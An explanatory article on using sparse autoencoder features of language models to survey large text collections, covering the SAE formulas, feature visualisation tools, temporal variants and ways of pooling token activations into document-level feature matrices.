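# Surveying large text collections through the learned features of language models

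## What does it mean to read a corpus through a language model's features?

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, converts any text it processes into long lists of numbers. Since 2023, researchers have had a workable way to split those lists into thousands of components called features. Many features respond to one recognisable property of the text, such as a legal citation, a request for advice or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. Surveying a corpus (a large collection of text) through features means running every document through a language model, recording which features respond and where, and using that record to find out what the collection contains.

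The method suits people who have a large collection of text, such as a million chatbot conversations or the training data for a company's next model, but don't know what to look for in it. The collection is too large for anyone to read in full, and people can't use a search engine without first choosing a search term.

Older tools do part of this. Counting words takes almost no computation and anyone can check the result, but a count doesn't distinguish a river bank from a savings bank, or detect sarcasm. A topic model groups words that often appear in the same documents, so that "inning", "pitcher" and "league" form a topic a person can recognise. But it still works from words, and it captures little about tone.

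Dense embeddings take context into account. A neural network turns each document into a list of perhaps 1,500 numbers, and documents with similar meanings get similar lists, which makes searching and grouping fast. But no single number has a clear meaning on its own. As O'Neill, Wu and colleagues explain in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), each property of the text is spread over many of the numbers, which also carry information about other properties. A user can see that two documents are close but not why, and cannot search for documents that are similar in tone alone.

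The remaining option is to have a language model annotate the documents, for example by asking whether each reply is rude or formal. This works for almost any property one can put into words. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that it becomes expensive at scale and that the answers can shift with the wording of the prompt. The researcher also has to know beforehand which property to ask about, and Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position* (2026), base their case for features on this limitation. A researcher can ask a model whether a text mentions dogs, but one who wants to know what predicts whether people click on a headline is still looking for the concept and cannot specify it in advance.

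### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model can process a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Because the layers mix in information from other tokens, "bank" gets different activations in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. In the news classifier that Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini studied in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the chosen layer produces 768 numbers per token, or 384,000 for a 500-token article.

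In some layers, each number is the output of a single unit, called a neuron. These numbers are hard to interpret one at a time because a neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition. Under this hypothesis, a model has more properties to represent than it has neurons, but any given text has only a few of those properties. The model can therefore assign each property its own direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. The small overlaps between these directions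 do little harm as long as few are in use at once.

By late 2026, researchers were disputing this account. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) accepted that some neurons are truly polysemantic, but found that short descriptions let a judge model predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. This test was easy because the comparison was with random text. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons are as sparse a set of units as learned features. Arguing the other side in *LLMs are not already clean,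 part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons per token. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

Part of this dispute is about what a neuron does to the model's output, which matters less to someone indexing text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Their opening example is a neuron that adds the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. That contribution to the output is coherent, but an index built on the neuron would put a hacking tool and a Gospel under one heading.

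### The sparse autoencoder

The tool that most text surveys use is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network that takes activations from the language model and learns to rebuild them from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. In the form that Peng and colleagues give, without the step that enforces sparsity, it has two parts:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big) \qquad \text{(encoder)}$$

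$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} \qquad \text{(decoder)}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation of one token, a list of $D$ numbers. The encoder turns it into $\mathbf{z}$, a list of $M$ numbers, one for each feature, where $M$ is usually several times $D$ or more. $W_{\text{enc}}$ is an $M \times D$ table of learned weights, and each row is a pattern that the encoder compares with $\mathbf{x}$. The three $\mathbf{b}$ terms are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A feature fires on a token when its entry $z_i$ is above zero. The decoder then produces $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, an approximation of the original activation. Column $i$ of the $D \times M$ table $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction for feature $i$, so $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is an offset plus a sum of directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature fires.

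Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} |z_i|$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, sums the feature activations, and the researcher chooses $\lambda$ to weight sparsity against accuracy. Some penalty of this kind is needed because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can reconstruct the same activation in infinitely many ways. Researchers favor sparse reconstructions because they assume that a whole corpus spans a vast number of concepts while a single sentence has only a few. They do not specify those concepts for the SAE.

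A sparse autoencoder can lower its L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving a feature's activation and doubling the length of its direction. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, prevented this by fixing every direction at the same length. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction. The penalty also lowers the activations of features that should be active. This effect, called shrinkage, is harder to remove, and *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites the resulting loss of reconstruction quality as its reason for abandoning L1.

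The usual alternative drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest entries of $\mathbf{z}$, setting the rest to zero. Kerrigan and colleagues used a dictionary of 6,144 features with $K = 8$. This avoids shrinkage, but a comma gets as many features as a dense technical term. Newer variants loosen the rule, for example by limiting the total number of active features across a batch of tokens or by learning a threshold for firing. The choice of $K$ matters a good deal. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. The top-$K$ method recovered 98.4% of them at $K = 20$ and 23.4% at $K = 50$. Recovery can't be measured this way on real text, because its true features are unknown.

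### One sentence, from tokens to labels

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. In one test, they gave the model the text 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels' and let it continue.

The text becomes a short row of tokens, and at the middle layer each token has a list of activations. The encoder converts each list into about a million numbers, one per feature. On an average token, fewer than 300 of these numbers are above zero. At this point a feature is only a numbered entry in a dictionary, such as 22,623. A person or, more often, a language model labels it by looking at other texts on which it fires and describing what they share. For this prompt, the researchers ranked features by average activation across the text, leaving out those that respond to the marker at its start, and separately by how much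 each one pushed the model towards "sad" rather than "happy" as the next word.

| Feature | Another text on which it fires | Rank by activation | Rank by effect on next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need or desire to be alone | "I just need space to think" | 1 | 1 |
| "be" in "want to be" | "He wants to be a doctor" | 2 | below 2 |
| The word "alone" | "I sit alone at home and cry" | 3 | below 2 |
| Sadness | "She's just lost her husband" | below 3 | 2 |

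A word count would have found "alone" and missed the rest. The top feature fires on a request for space that contains neither "alone" nor "want", and the sadness feature fires although John never says he is sad. A single token can also activate features at several levels of generality. On "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest features include one for that bridge, one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

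### A feature is not a concept

Peng and colleagues distinguish features from concepts. A feature is a number that the SAE computes, while a concept is a quality of the text that a person can state in words. A feature is interpretable when its values track the presence or absence of one concept. Many features are not interpretable, so a list of features is not necessarily a list of concepts.

Cunningham and colleagues listed the first five features in one of their dictionaries, without selecting among them, and gave GPT-4's description of each with a score for how well it predicted where the feature fired. The scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. The highest-scoring description was for a feature that responds to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns, so even this feature hardly corresponds to a single concept.

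Good features can mislead too, because the natural label may be slightly off. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is better labeled "errors in code" than "typos". It fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python program, but Templeton and colleagues found that it also responded clearly to division by zero and did not respond to typos in English prose. Some concepts have no feature at all. The same model could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary, with some 34 million entries, had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. A general feature may also be inactive where a narrower one fires in its place, so, as Lamsiyah and colleagues warn, an inactive feature does not show that the information is absent.

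### From explaining the model to reading the text

The table above has two rankings because Anthropic's researchers wanted to know why the model wrote "sad". Researchers built SAEs to answer questions like this, but a feature's activation strength is a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. On a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect on the answer. The feature for California, which the model needed to answer "Sacramento", ranked 97th by activation.

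When someone surveys a corpus through a language model's features, the text is the object of study and the model is the instrument for reading it. The model's own workings matter only insofar as they distort that reading. Jiang and colleagues call this model the reader model. It need not have written the text, so one model and one SAE can be used on documents from any source. Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with an SAE of 65,536 features on its layer 50, to study answers from Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and comments that people had left on the internet. For each document they kept the highest activation of every feature, which gives a list of thousands of properties from a single pass. They can reuse that list for the next question without running the documents through a model again.

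This change of purpose also reduces what has to be proved. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate the claim that a feature's description predicts where it fires from the claim that the model actually computes with that feature. An explanation of the model needs both claims, but a survey of text does not need the second, so the dispute over neurons does not invalidate it. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are in some deep sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

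A survey needs a good SAE, and an SAE's features depend on how it was made. The SAE in the Llama study learned its features from a million chatbot conversations, so it probably has more features for the things people ask chatbots about than for, say, medieval charters. Jiang and colleagues also found labels for only 61,521 of its 65,536 features. They suggest this may be because Goodfire, which made the SAE, had removed many harmful ones. If so, the gap would be a problem for anyone looking for harmful text.

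### How the method developed

Sparse, readable text representations predate the current models; Lamsiyah and colleagues trace a precedent for sentences to 2018. Cunningham and colleagues in September 2023, and Bricken and colleagues that October, showed that SAEs could extract readable features from small language models. Bricken and colleagues also published a page showing every active feature on each token of 25 texts, an early example of starting with a text and seeing which features it activates. Templeton and colleagues scaled the method up to a commercial model in May 2024. That August, O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on dense embeddings of about 425,000 abstracts of astronomy and computer science papers, so that each feature described a whole abstract instead of a token.

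In 2025 Rajiv Movva and colleagues released HypotheSAEs, which looks for features that predict an outcome, such as clicks on headlines or the party of a speaker in Congress. In large evaluations that year, SAEs did worse than simple baselines at detecting known concepts and steering models, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would put less effort into them. Peng and colleagues responded in 2026 that those tests had all started from a concept somebody had already named. Researchers continued to apply SAEs to text. Jiang and colleagues used one set of features to compare, correlate, cluster and search documents, and by September 2026 *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* had used features in place of the text when estimating causal effects.

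## How do tools show where a feature fires inside a document?

A reader can start from either a feature or a passage. The feature-first view lists passages where a chosen feature fires and shades each token by how strongly the feature fires there. The text-first view lists the features active in a chosen passage, as in the table for "John feels" above. McDougall (2024), in *SAE Visualizer*, built both views into a free software library modeled on Anthropic's displays.

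The feature-first view helps a user find out what a particular feature, such as entry 22,623 in a dictionary, responds to. The text-first view helps a user make sense of a puzzling document, but it soon produces too many results to read. An SAE that keeps eight features per token records 4,000 firings on a 500-token article, so the tool has to rank them, and the ranking method affects what the user sees. Sorting by highest activation puts a feature that fires once and very strongly first, while summing activations may put first a feature that fires weakly on every line.

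*SAEDashboard* (Decode Research, 2024) adapts McDougall's library to produce feature pages in bulk, including pages for Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the features of open models. The site's search covers about 50 million features and similar objects. Visitors can search the labels or paste in a text, which the site runs through a model to find the features that respond most. The site includes recent models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and hosts Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, the model that Jiang and colleagues used as their reader.

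### The parts of a feature page

The main part of a feature page is a list of top examples, the snippets of text on which the feature fires most strongly. Templeton and colleagues took their snippets from the 20 highest-ranking texts for each feature and colored the tokens from white (not firing) to orange (firing most strongly).

A feature's top examples depend on the texts searched. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pool for the Gemma 2 features on Neuronpedia holds 36,864 segments of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens. If a feature responds to something rare in that pool, even its top example may be a poor match. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe a related problem with a small model trained only on simplified Python code. The top examples from ordinary Python files made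 no sense until the team removed or replaced comments and names that were absent from the model's training data. It is therefore better to draw examples from the corpus being surveyed than to rely on the ones a website shows.

Top examples also make a feature look more specific than it is. One feature in the news classifier of Kerrigan and colleagues fires most strongly on "weapons" and "bombs" in articles about nuclear arms. At weaker activations, between 1.58 and 2.02, it fires on mentions of troops bound for Afghanistan and a threat from Pakistan, so in that range it seems to track international conflict in general. A second feature fires most strongly on mentions of the Space Shuttle, but at weaker activations it also fires on mentions of the USS *Enterprise* and on the word "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space.

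Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activations for each of four features matched a proposed description. The strong activations all matched well, and the match got worse as activations weakened. They offer several explanations. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence, or a feature may respond strongly to central cases and weakly to related ones, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does with other San Francisco landmarks. The SAE may also separate features imperfectly, or the description may be slightly wrong. Setting very weak activations to zero can help, and it worsens reconstruction only slightly. But the researchers chose features with unusually simple meanings to make rating easier, so these results are probably better than average.

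A histogram shows how a feature's activations are distributed from weak to strong. It is useful alongside the top examples because, if most documents fall in the weak range, those examples represent only a small minority of the documents a survey will count.

Many pages also let users enter their own text. A person who thinks a feature means "nuclear weapons" can type a sentence about a nuclear family and see whether the feature fires on any token. Li and colleagues designed ConceptViz to suggest other features with similar activation patterns when the expected one does not fire. Neuronpedia pages list the next words that a feature makes more likely. This list mainly concerns the model's behavior, but it sometimes explains why a feature fires in an odd place.

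### SAEfarer and a classifier's mistakes

In September 2026 Kerrigan and colleagues published SAEfarer, a tool for investigating why a text classifier makes certain errors. It runs inside a Jupyter notebook, a common workspace for data analysis. In the main example, the classifier sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech.

For each feature, SAEfarer computes an activation rate:

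$$\text{activation rate} = \frac{\text{documents in which the feature fires on at least one token}}{\text{all documents}}$$

This is the same quantity as feature frequency. The tool then builds a confusion matrix from the documents in which the feature fires. This table counts how often the classifier predicted each class for articles of each true class. To rank features, the user picks a predicted class and a true class. With Business as the predicted class and Sci/Tech as the true class, the top features are those whose articles the classifier most often mistakes for business news when they are about technology. The wildcards "Any" and "Different" widen the search. Setting the predicted class to "Any" and the true class to "Different" ranks features by overall error rate.

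A feature that fires in only two articles, both misclassified, has an error rate of 100% and goes to the top of such a ranking, so the user has to check the activation rate beside it. The rankings don't account for how strongly a feature fires, so an article that says "shuttled" counts as much towards the Space Shuttle feature as one about a launch. A feature that often accompanies an error also may not have caused it, as Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge.

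In a pilot study, five PhD students who worked on interpretability and already knew about SAEs tried the tool. Each joined a two-hour video call with a tutorial, practice questions, 30 minutes of free exploration of the news classifier and an interview. On a standard usability questionnaire, they gave the tool scores between 70 and 90 out of 100, with a mean of 79, which counts as "Good". These few experts found the tool pleasant to use, but the pilot did not measure whether they understood the classifier correctly afterwards.

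In the interviews, the students liked the error rankings but wanted to read whole articles instead of a few words on each side of the strongest token. For some features with high error rates, the classifier's mistakes looked reasonable, and the snippet alone was not enough to tell whether the classifier or the official label was wrong. Most students also wanted to see every feature active on a given text, a text-first view that SAEfarer lacks. One thought the SAEs were not very good. A snippet copied into the test box could also produce different activations from the ones shown, which also depended on the rest of the article.

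### The shaded token and the evidence for it

Shading marks the tokens where a feature is active, which may not be the words that express the concept. The encoder works on a token's activations, and most language models compute these from the token and everything before it. A dark token therefore means that the feature is active once the model has read that far, and the words responsible may be much earlier. In SAEfarer's news classifier, the words responsible may also come later, because it uses BERT, a model that reads in both directions.

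*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies SAEs to the part of a model that brings in information from other tokens, where researchers can split a feature's activation into contributions from each position. In "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", one feature fires on "isn't". The largest contributions come from "is" (0.52), "friend" (0.31) and "Dave" (0.11). A feature page would shade "isn't", even though its two tokens contribute almost nothing to the activation (0.00 and −0.01).

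Features often fire on punctuation. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) cites earlier findings that the activations at a full stop carry a summary of the sentence before it, and that models gather information about a person at the last token of the person's name. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes a feature that fires on full stops in baking recipes and makes "Then" and "Afterwards" more likely as the next word. A similar feature fires on full stops and line breaks in technical writing and makes "Additionally" and "However" more likely.

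Labels can hide such differences. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists at least eight features whose labels all describe the ends of sentences or clauses. Some may respond only to those endings, but a researcher who discards every "punctuation" feature as noise could lose one that detects recipes well.

Many features fire mostly on particular words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much of a feature's total activation falls on its 30 strongest vocabulary tokens. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked features had more than half of their activation on those tokens. Shading locates these features well, though a plain word search might find much the same passages.

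A feature may also fire on only part of a relevant passage. Der and colleagues note that features for broader concepts often fire at scattered positions. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* that after a feature fires, the model's later activations still point partly in that feature's direction. This signal fades more slowly in a real document than in a series of sentences taken from unrelated documents, so it seems to reflect the continuing subject. Unshaded text between two shaded tokens may therefore still be about the same topic.

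The following example, including its features and values, is invented. The passage is "The parcel came on Friday. I had paid for Tuesday."

| Token | Parcels and delivery | Complaint about lateness | End of sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| parcel | 6.2 | 0 | 0 |
| came | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| . | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| I | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| had | 0 | 0 | 0 |
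| paid | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| for | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0 |
| . | 0 | 5.1 | 4.3 |

The complaint depends on two days, Friday and Tuesday, but the complaint feature does not fire on "Friday". Nothing up to that word suggests that the parcel is late, and a model that reads from left to right does not update its activations on earlier words. The darkest token is the final full stop. A snippet that began at "I had paid" would leave out half of the evidence and make the feature appear to fire in error. The delivery feature marks little besides "parcel", although the whole passage is about a delivery.

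A reader can find which words made a feature fire by deleting some and running the passage through the model again. If the complaint feature depends on "on Friday", it should weaken or disappear when those words are removed. This takes a few seconds for one passage but isn't practical for every hit in a large corpus, so a tool should at least show the sentences before the shaded token.

### Documents reduced to a single list

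With some SAEs, tools can't highlight the tokens where a feature fires. The SAEs that O'Neill and colleagues trained on dense embeddings produce one set of feature values per abstract, because the embedding model combines all the words into a single vector before the SAE receives them. A high value for a feature about galaxies indicates that the abstract concerns galaxies, but not which sentence produced the value.

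Der and colleagues give up location deliberately. They take the activations $\mathbf{x}_t$ of all the tokens in a span $T$, such as one turn in a conversation, and train an SAE on their average:

$$\bar{\mathbf{x}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\mathbf{x}_t$$

Averaging the activations over a span to get $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ largely cancels out details that vary from token to token, while topic and tone remain. The average doesn't depend on the order of the activations, so no calculation on $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ alone can recover their positions.

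In both cases, a tool can cut the text into pieces and compute features for each. This shows the user which paragraph a feature fires in, but not which word. Smaller pieces give a more exact location but less context. If the embedding model processes each piece separately, the embedding of a paragraph that opens with "She denied it" won't reflect who she is or what she denied. Averaging activations avoids part of this problem because the model can process the whole document before the tool divides it.

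In return, the averaged features give a better overall description. One chatbot reply in the study wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The averaged features included one for incorrect answers to number puzzles, while the per-token features covered digits and arithmetic but not the error. In a wider test, the researchers had Claude compare lists of feature labels with detailed summaries of 2,000 turns. Claude judged the averaged features' list more complete than the list of features with the highest single-token activations in 79.7% of comparisons. But the per-token list worked better when a judge had to pick the right turn out of ten from the labels alone. It led to the right turn 95.0% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the averaged list, because rare details help more to identify a text.

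Averaging features across a document saves more as the document gets longer. A 30,023-token research paper on computer graphics produces about 3.8 million firings at 128 features per token, while the average keeps only 128 values. Those 128 still included features for computer graphics, deep learning and academic writing, even though the SAE was trained on chatbot turns about 150 times shorter than the paper. They also included a feature for video game tips and lore, which is probably a related but incorrect match. Der and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does.

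### Features that stay steady over a passage

An alternative is to keep one value per token but make some features less jumpy. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve 20% of the dictionary for high-level features, which should change slowly, and leave the other 80% free to follow individual words. During training they take pairs of neighboring tokens from $N$ texts at a time and add this term to the loss:

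$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\big(\mathbf{z}^{(i)}_{t},\mathbf{z}^{(i)}_{t-1}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\big(\mathbf{z}^{(i)}_{t},\mathbf{z}^{(j)}_{t-1}\big)}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}^{(i)}_{t}$ holds only the high-level features of token $t$ in text $i$, and $s$ is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way. The term is small when a token's high-level features resemble those of the token before it and differ from those in the other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, the SAE could make the term small by using features that never change. A second term makes the same comparison starting from the earlier token.

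The researchers joined an excerpt from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and part of the Bhagavad Gita. The strongest features of their SAE changed where one text met the next, and a feature for worship and spiritual practices was active on the Gita. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE fluctuated from token to token through all three texts. In a similar test with four texts, some features kept firing after an unrelated text had begun, so a user would see shading on text that has nothing to do with the feature's label. The researchers suggest that the model itself retains earlier context.

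The method may also be less reliable than these pictures suggest. Bhalla and colleagues measured smoothness by a feature's largest jump between neighboring tokens, relative to the change in the model's activations, so a lower score means a smoother feature. On Gemma 2 2B, the high-level features scored 0.10 and the rest 0.15. Luo and colleagues got the same two figures when they trained the method themselves. But on the smaller model Pythia-160M, the high-level features scored 0.18 and the rest 0.11, even though the method is meant to make the high-level features smoother.

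Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, object to a more basic assumption. An ordinary SAE treats each token as if it had nothing to do with the one before, yet the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variation in a token's activations. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits the activation in two:

$$\mathbf{x}_t = \mathbf{x}_{p,t} + \mathbf{x}_{n,t}$$

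A learned attention layer computes the predictable part $\mathbf{x}_{p,t}$ from earlier tokens. The novel part $\mathbf{x}_{n,t}$ is the remainder, which a sparse code represents much as an SAE would.

The researchers tested the split on 50 synthetic stories with clear boundaries between events. The predictable codes of two tokens were much more alike when the tokens came from the same event. Ordinary SAE features showed little of this pattern and tended to group tokens by word, such as one "and" with another. In chatbot conversations, only the predictable part cleanly separated the user's words from the assistant's. It could help divide a long transcript into scenes or speakers before anyone looks at individual features. The short list of features to label and shade has to come from the novel part, because the predictable part is not sparse. The researchers used the novel part to make ordinary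 feature pages for concepts such as optimism and slang.

Both methods decide in advance which part of the code will carry context. Luo and colleagues instead let each feature learn how long it should last. Each feature has a running state $r$. At every token $t$ the SAE mixes the feature's new activation $z_t$ with the previous state, in a proportion $\lambda$ that it learns separately for each feature:

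$$r_t = (1-\lambda)\,z_t + \lambda\,r_{t-1}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the state halves at each token where the feature does not fire, while with $\lambda = 0.99$ halving takes about 69 such tokens. Most features were fast and fired relatively often on nouns, while slow ones fired more on punctuation and conjunctions. The slowest 1% of features still track the subject of a text well, even though the researchers used no subject labels to choose them. But they are harder to describe. On Gemma, a judge model's predictions from short descriptions scored 0.79 for slow features and 0.89 for fast ones.

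In a test with malicious instructions planted in emails and web pages, fast features were among the best at detecting the instructions at the end of the planted text. Up to 350 tokens later, their accuracy had fallen towards chance, while slow features still carried a signal. Someone reading a long document could therefore use slow features to find the relevant section and fast ones to find the wording. However, shading text by a slow feature's state would widen the gap between the highlighted text and the words that triggered the feature, because the state can stay high long after them. It is also unclear how well this works for book-length texts, because Luo and colleagues trained on sequences of only 256 tokens.

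## How do activations become a map of a whole collection?

To survey a collection, a researcher needs one value per feature for each document, so that a two-line message and a ten-page paper can go into the same table. Most SAEs produce a list of feature values for each token, and pooling combines these into one list per document.

### Four ways to pool

Let $z_{t,i}$ be the activation of feature $i$ on token $t$, in a document of $T$ tokens. Researchers mostly use one of four values:

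$$\underbrace{\max_t z_{t,i}}_{\text{maximum}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} z_{t,i}}_{\text{mean}} \qquad \underbrace{\sum_{t} z_{t,i}}_{\text{sum}} \qquad \underbrace{\sum_{t} \mathbf{1}\{z_{t,i} > q_i\}}_{\text{count}}$$

The maximum is the feature's strongest activation in the document. The sum is the total of all its activations, and the mean is that total divided by the document's length. The count is the number of tokens on which the activation exceeds a threshold $q_i$.

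In the following invented example, document A is a note of 5 tokens, B an email of 20 and C a chat transcript of 100. The table lists every activation above zero.

| Document | Complaint | Delivery | Thanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (5 tokens) | 3, 3 | 2 | none |
| B (20 tokens) | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| C (100 tokens) | 2 on each of ten tokens | 4, 1 | 1, 1 |

Pooling gives these values, always in the order complaint, delivery, thanks:

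| Pooling | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3, 2, 0 | 5, 1, 3 | 2, 4, 1 |
| Mean | 1.2, 0.4, 0 | 0.25, 0.2, 0.15 | 0.2, 0.05, 0.02 |
| Sum | 6, 2, 0 | 5, 4, 3 | 20, 5, 2 |
| Count above 2.5 | 2, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |

Someone looking for complaints would open B first if the documents were ranked by maximum, A if by mean, and C if by sum. The choice also changes how a single document is described. C is mainly about a delivery according to its maximum values, but mainly a complaint according to its sums.

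The right ranking depends on the question. In a LessWrong post about the Llama study, Jiang and Sun explained that they chose the maximum because they cared about the largest extent to which a property appears in a text. They had not tested the alternatives thoroughly, and they expected another rule to be better at distinguishing a short text where a property occurs once from a long text where it recurs.

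The mean also makes that distinction poorly. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) points out that a feature can reach the same mean by firing moderately throughout a text or by spiking once. In the example, B's single outburst gives a mean of 0.25, and C's ten mild grumbles give 0.2. In a long document, one strong remark barely raises the mean.

The few published comparisons disagree on which pooling method works best. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared three ways of pooling a model's activations to detect environmental, social and governance content. The maximum worked best on the social and governance tasks, which seemed harder. This may be because the maximum preserves a few strong signals. On the environmental task, the last token's activation alone did better. These were ordinary activations, so the results are only indirect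 evidence about SAE features. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) pooled SAE features for a search engine and found that the sum worked slightly but consistently better than the maximum. They attribute this to the maximum discarding the evidence in repeated weak firings.

A plain sum of activations grows with document length and repetition. Clavié and colleagues therefore take its square root, so nine times the total activation gives only three times the weight. Their scoring formula also corrects for document length. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) keeps only the $N$ strongest features on each token before summing, which prevents faint activations from accumulating.

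Counting deals with faint activations more directly. In *Model Directions, Not Words*, Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) set $q_i$ separately for each feature, at the 80th percentile of its nonzero activations on the SAE's original training data. A token then counts only if the feature fires as strongly as in the top fifth of those activations. A single threshold would not suit every feature, because one may rarely exceed 3 while another often reaches 40. Raising the threshold should also remove many of the false hits that are common at weak activations, but it can remove real signals too. In the example, C's complaint count is zero, which is correct if the ten weak firings were noise and wrong if the customer was mildly unhappy throughout.

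### Why long documents seem to contain more of everything

To compare collections, Jiang and colleagues ignore how strongly a feature activates and record only whether it is present. If any activation above zero counts as present, a document's length strongly affects which features are recorded.

The Llama SAE has on average 121 active features per token out of 65,536, so an average feature fires on about one token in 540. If firings on different tokens were independent, the chance of at least one in a document of $T$ tokens would be

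$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{540}\right)^{T}$$

The formula gives about 9% for a 50-token message and 98% for a 2,000-token essay. Real firings are not independent, however. A feature for astronomy fires many times in a few texts and never in most others, so length inflates its numbers much less. The formula fits best when a feature fires more or less at random, and researchers least want to count those hits.

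This matters whenever the texts in two collections differ in typical length. If one chatbot writes replies twice as long as another's, its replies will appear to have more hedging, more lists and more apologies, even if the two write in the same style. A researcher can reduce the problem by comparing texts of similar length, cutting documents into equal pieces or setting the threshold above zero. Jiang and colleagues describe a slightly stricter rule that counts a document only if the feature is active on more than one token. This removes isolated activations but doesn't correct for length.

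### The document-by-feature matrix

Stacking the pooled lists gives a matrix $X$ with one row per document and one column per feature. A row is the SAE embedding of a document. A column shows where in the collection one feature turns up. With $N$ documents and a threshold $\tau_i$ that need not be zero, its feature frequency is

$$f_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{X_{d,i} > \tau_i\}$$

With maximum pooling, the example gives this matrix:

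| | Complaint | Delivery | Thanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Frequency, threshold 0 | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Frequency, threshold 2.5 | 67% | 33% | 33% |

A researcher could conclude from the same nine numbers that a third of the documents concern deliveries or that all of them do, depending on the threshold and the pooling rule. A feature frequency therefore means little unless the researcher reports both choices.

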